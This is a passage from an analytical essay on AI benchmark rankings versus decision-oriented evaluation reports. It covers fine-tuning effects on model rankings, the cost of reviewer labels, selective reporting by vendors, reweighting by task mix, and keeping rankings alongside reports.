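Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The last row comes from principal component analysis, which finds the single number per model that best accounts for its scores on all the benchmarks. After the models were fine-tuned, that number explained 86% of the variation in scores, and it tended to be higher for models trained with more computing power.

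Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and the largest will usually beat the smallest. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between models of similar size, where the agreement could well be lower.

#### Using a model as it comes

A company that will fine-tune a model on its own data has good reason to use such a ranking, since it compares what the models can do after training. Zhang and colleagues found that base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, rank nearly the same by how well they predict ordinary text before fine-tuning as by their benchmark results afterward ($\tau$ of 0.78).

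The ranking after fine-tuning is much less useful to someone who deploys a model as released. On Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, Qwen1.5-14B came about 50th of the 61 models as released, behind a GPT-2 model a fortieth of its size. After fine-tuning, it came about 14th. A company that chose it for the later rank but didn't fine-tune it would get the performance that ranked about 50th. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend testing models as released to find out whether they are ready to deploy.

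Wang and Heckel found something similar in reasoning models. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained further to reason about maths, and whose published scores were about 27 percentage points higher on average. They then trained every model, first by rewarding it for solving one example with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's questions, with its own most common answer to each treated as correct. The gap nearly vanished, although one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage.

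For a researcher, this suggests that the extra training mostly taught familiarity with the test and little new reasoning. This may not matter to a buyer whose problems resemble the benchmark's and who won't train the model, because the extra 27 points are real for that buyer. If the buyer's problems are different, neither the original nor the adjusted scores show how the models will do on them.

Fine-tuning before the test also requires choosing training data, and many benchmarks have no training set. Wang and Heckel trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

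Leaderboards that combine many tasks are even less reliable. Hardt points out that adding weak models to some popular leaderboards of this kind can change the order of the top models. As we saw, the order at the top of SWE-bench Verified is also mostly unresolved. So rankings deserve a good deal of trust in image recognition, but less for the models that most companies now buy.

### If the outcomes exist, why not benchmark on them?

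The third premise is that a report would show which decisions are open. To write such a report, a publisher needs to know the right action for at least some candidates. But a publisher with maintainers' verdicts on 1,000 patches could rank the models by those verdicts and ignore the automated tests.

This objection is right when the goal is to choose a model. A benchmark that measures how many of a model's patches maintainers would merge, as FrontierCode is meant to, is better for that purpose than an audit of a benchmark that doesn't measure this.

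A settled share isn't enough for deciding about individual patches. When a new patch arrives, a maintainer has a test result and a list of changed files, and she needs a rule that connects them to an action. Evidence groups provide one such rule. A classifier trained on verdicts from earlier patches provides another, and it may well be better, as Mansouri and Arai's classifier was on Tox21 once it could use chemical structure. A publisher who has the labels should therefore consider releasing a trained rule as well as a settled share.

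The objection is usually answered by saying that a small calibration set is enough. Mansouri and Arai's own replay on Tox21 is a poor example of this, because it took about 2,200 labels to settle roughly 15 of the other compounds. Their break-even price also leaves out the cost of those labels.

A small set works much better for showing that a score does *not* support an action, because two members of a group that need different actions are enough. If a share $p$ of the group calls for one action and the rest for the other, someone who checks members at random will see both kinds after, on average,

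$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

checks. In the illustrative report, 20% of the passing one-file patches were bad, so a maintainer would need about five reviews to find both a good one and a bad one. For the passing patches that changed several files, 40% of which were good, she would need about three. At $40 a review, the publisher could show for around $340 that a pass doesn't settle what to do with either kind of patch.

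Confirming that evidence is enough to decide an action costs far more than showing that it isn't. By the earlier calculation, showing that under 1% of the failing patches are worth merging takes 299 reviews with no exceptions, or about $12,000. Estimating the 20% figure to within five points would take about 250 reviews. The circularity objection is therefore serious for a full report but barely applies to a quick check, which is enough to stop a company from merging every patch that passes.

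### Choosing flattering evidence

A publisher can get a high settled share by choosing an action that almost never varies. Suppose a vendor reports on the action "send this patch for a security review", and only one of 1,000 patches needs a review. If that patch shares its record with four others, the settled share is 99.5%. But the best rule based on the evidence still misses the one patch that matters, as does the best rule that ignores the evidence. The ratio $\rho$, which compares the two rules, is therefore 1, and readers can use it to detect the problem. The vendor could also raise the settled share by defining the evidence very finely, which readers could detect from the size of the groups.

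Mansouri and Arai want evaluators to declare the evidence and the action beforehand. The digital fingerprint in their locked replay proves that nobody altered the saved plan afterwards, but not that there was only one plan. A vendor could lock twenty plans and publish the one that came out best. If each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

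To prevent this, the vendor would have to register its plan publicly before anyone saw the results. Evaluation Cards already has a field for a link to such a plan.

Rankings leave just as much room for selection. A company with a choice of 231 benchmarks can highlight the ones it wins, and it can also try many versions of a model. Sadeghi and colleagues recount how Meta tested numerous private variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, before it released Llama 4. The version it entered was tuned for chat and differed substantially from the model it released. A report would at least print the action and the evidence next to the result, so readers could see what the publisher had chosen, but this would not help those who look only at the settled share.

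### One benchmark, many users

A public benchmark can have thousands of users, and its publisher can't write a report for each. For differences in the mix of work, there is a simple remedy. Gans, in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's commonest tasks are the ones it handles worst. With $b_k$ as the share of the benchmark in category $k$, $w_k$ as the share of the organisation's work, and $L_k$ as the error rate, the difference is

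$$\sum_k (w_k - b_k)\,L_k$$

Suppose half of a customer-service benchmark consists of simple questions, with a 5% error rate, and the other half consists of refund requests, with a 25% error rate. The overall error rate is 15%, but a company whose requests are 90% refunds should expect 23%. It can work this out only if the publisher reports the two categories separately, as Gans recommends. Five of the eight researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed also wanted scores for separate tasks.

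Reweighting doesn't help a company that cares about an outcome the benchmark doesn't measure. If the benchmark counts a refund as correct when the customer gets the money, no category score shows whether the company's policy allowed the refund. One interviewee in *More than Marketing?* built safety benchmarks around his own company's policy and couldn't use public ones for this reason.

Such a company has to write part of the report itself. The publisher can cover a few common actions and release the results for each item. The company can then add its own verdicts to a sample of those results. This division of labour seems sensible because only the company knows what it will do with the model, and many product teams already build internal tests.

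Outsiders need access to a benchmark's items to judge its runs by a different standard, but the most realistic items often can't be made public. K-Dense will release K-Bench's scores but not the requests, the attachments or the models' output, because they contain users' private material. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic but can't judge the runs again. When the items are private, the publisher would have to do any extra labelling or let a trusted outsider do it.

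### Would anyone decide better?

The fourth premise has the least evidence. Mansouri and Arai's replays compare decision rules that a computer applied, and much of the improvement was certain in advance because the rules measured the answer. The replays don't show what a procurement manager would do with a settled share.

There are reasons to expect little from such reports. One of the researchers that Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed didn't understand what it meant for a model to score 68% or 72% on MMLU, and a completion curve is harder to read than a single score. When asked what leaderboards lacked, seven of the eight interviewees mentioned cost, and some wanted confidence intervals or failure rates. Nobody seems to have asked for the share of decisions that the evidence settles, although they had probably never seen that figure reported.

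*More than Marketing?* uses a standard theory of why people adopt new technology, which considers how useful they expect it to be, how easy it is to use, whether others use it, and whether they have the support to use it. Benchmarks did well on everything except usefulness to product and policy teams. Reports might make benchmarks more useful to these teams, but also harder to use.

On the other hand, a report can be useful even if few people read it. If most people choose models on a colleague's recommendation, it may be enough for the colleague to have read it. A team setting a rule for a whole company, such as which patches to merge without reading them, also has more reason to study the numbers than someone choosing a chatbot to use for an afternoon.

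An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give some buyers a ranking and others the ranking plus a report, ask each group to choose a model and a rule for using it, and then measure how the choices turned out. A third group could get the ranking and one sentence about what the score doesn't support. If that group did as well as the one with the full report, publishers could skip most of the work of reporting.

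### Keeping both

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that publishers should add reports. Dropping the rankings would need a further argument and would have real drawbacks.

Rankings are cheap to produce. Running K-Bench's nine models cost $3,649 and judging them cost another $997, or under $3 a run in total. One maintainer's review in the illustrative report costs more than ten times as much as a run. Cheap tests let researchers try many ideas and quickly find out which ones work.

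Rankings also help people who have no deployment in mind. AlexNet, a neural network, beat its rivals on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points in 2012, and researchers adopted training techniques such as dropout because these improved results on the same benchmark. In biology, a contest to predict protein structures has run since 1994, and the creators of a program that far outperformed earlier entries shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. If the organisers had needed to agree on a deployment action and pay to measure its outcome first, these contests might have started much later or not at all.

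A shared ranking also makes it easy to compare results across groups. One academic in *More than Marketing?* said that "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". But this advantage comes from sharing a benchmark, and it disappears when each company highlights its own.

Mansouri and Arai don't propose replacing rankings. They say that accuracy, calibration and the other usual measures remain useful for comparing models, judging their reliability and deciding which data to collect. They want the extra fields when a benchmark guides deployment, procurement or scientific screening. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework, ImageNet's rankings similarly count as a measure of progress, but a decision has to meet extra conditions.

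Environmental regulators already use benchmarks in this limited way. *More than Marketing?* describes quality benchmarks for chemicals in water, which screen out cases of negligible concern and mark the rest for investigation. Nobody is supposed to base the final decision on the benchmark alone.

This middle position is the most convincing, but it leaves open who has to write the report. Benchmark creators often can't control how others use their benchmarks, and an academic group that built a test for research shouldn't have to pay for maintainers' verdicts because a vendor later advertised the score. It would be fairer to expect the report from whoever cites the score as a reason to act. The academic group would need to publish the results for each item and state what the benchmark is for. A vendor who says customers can merge its model's patches unread because 70% pass the tests would need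 to give them the full report. Until it does, a customer can ask a maintainer to read ten of the passing patches.
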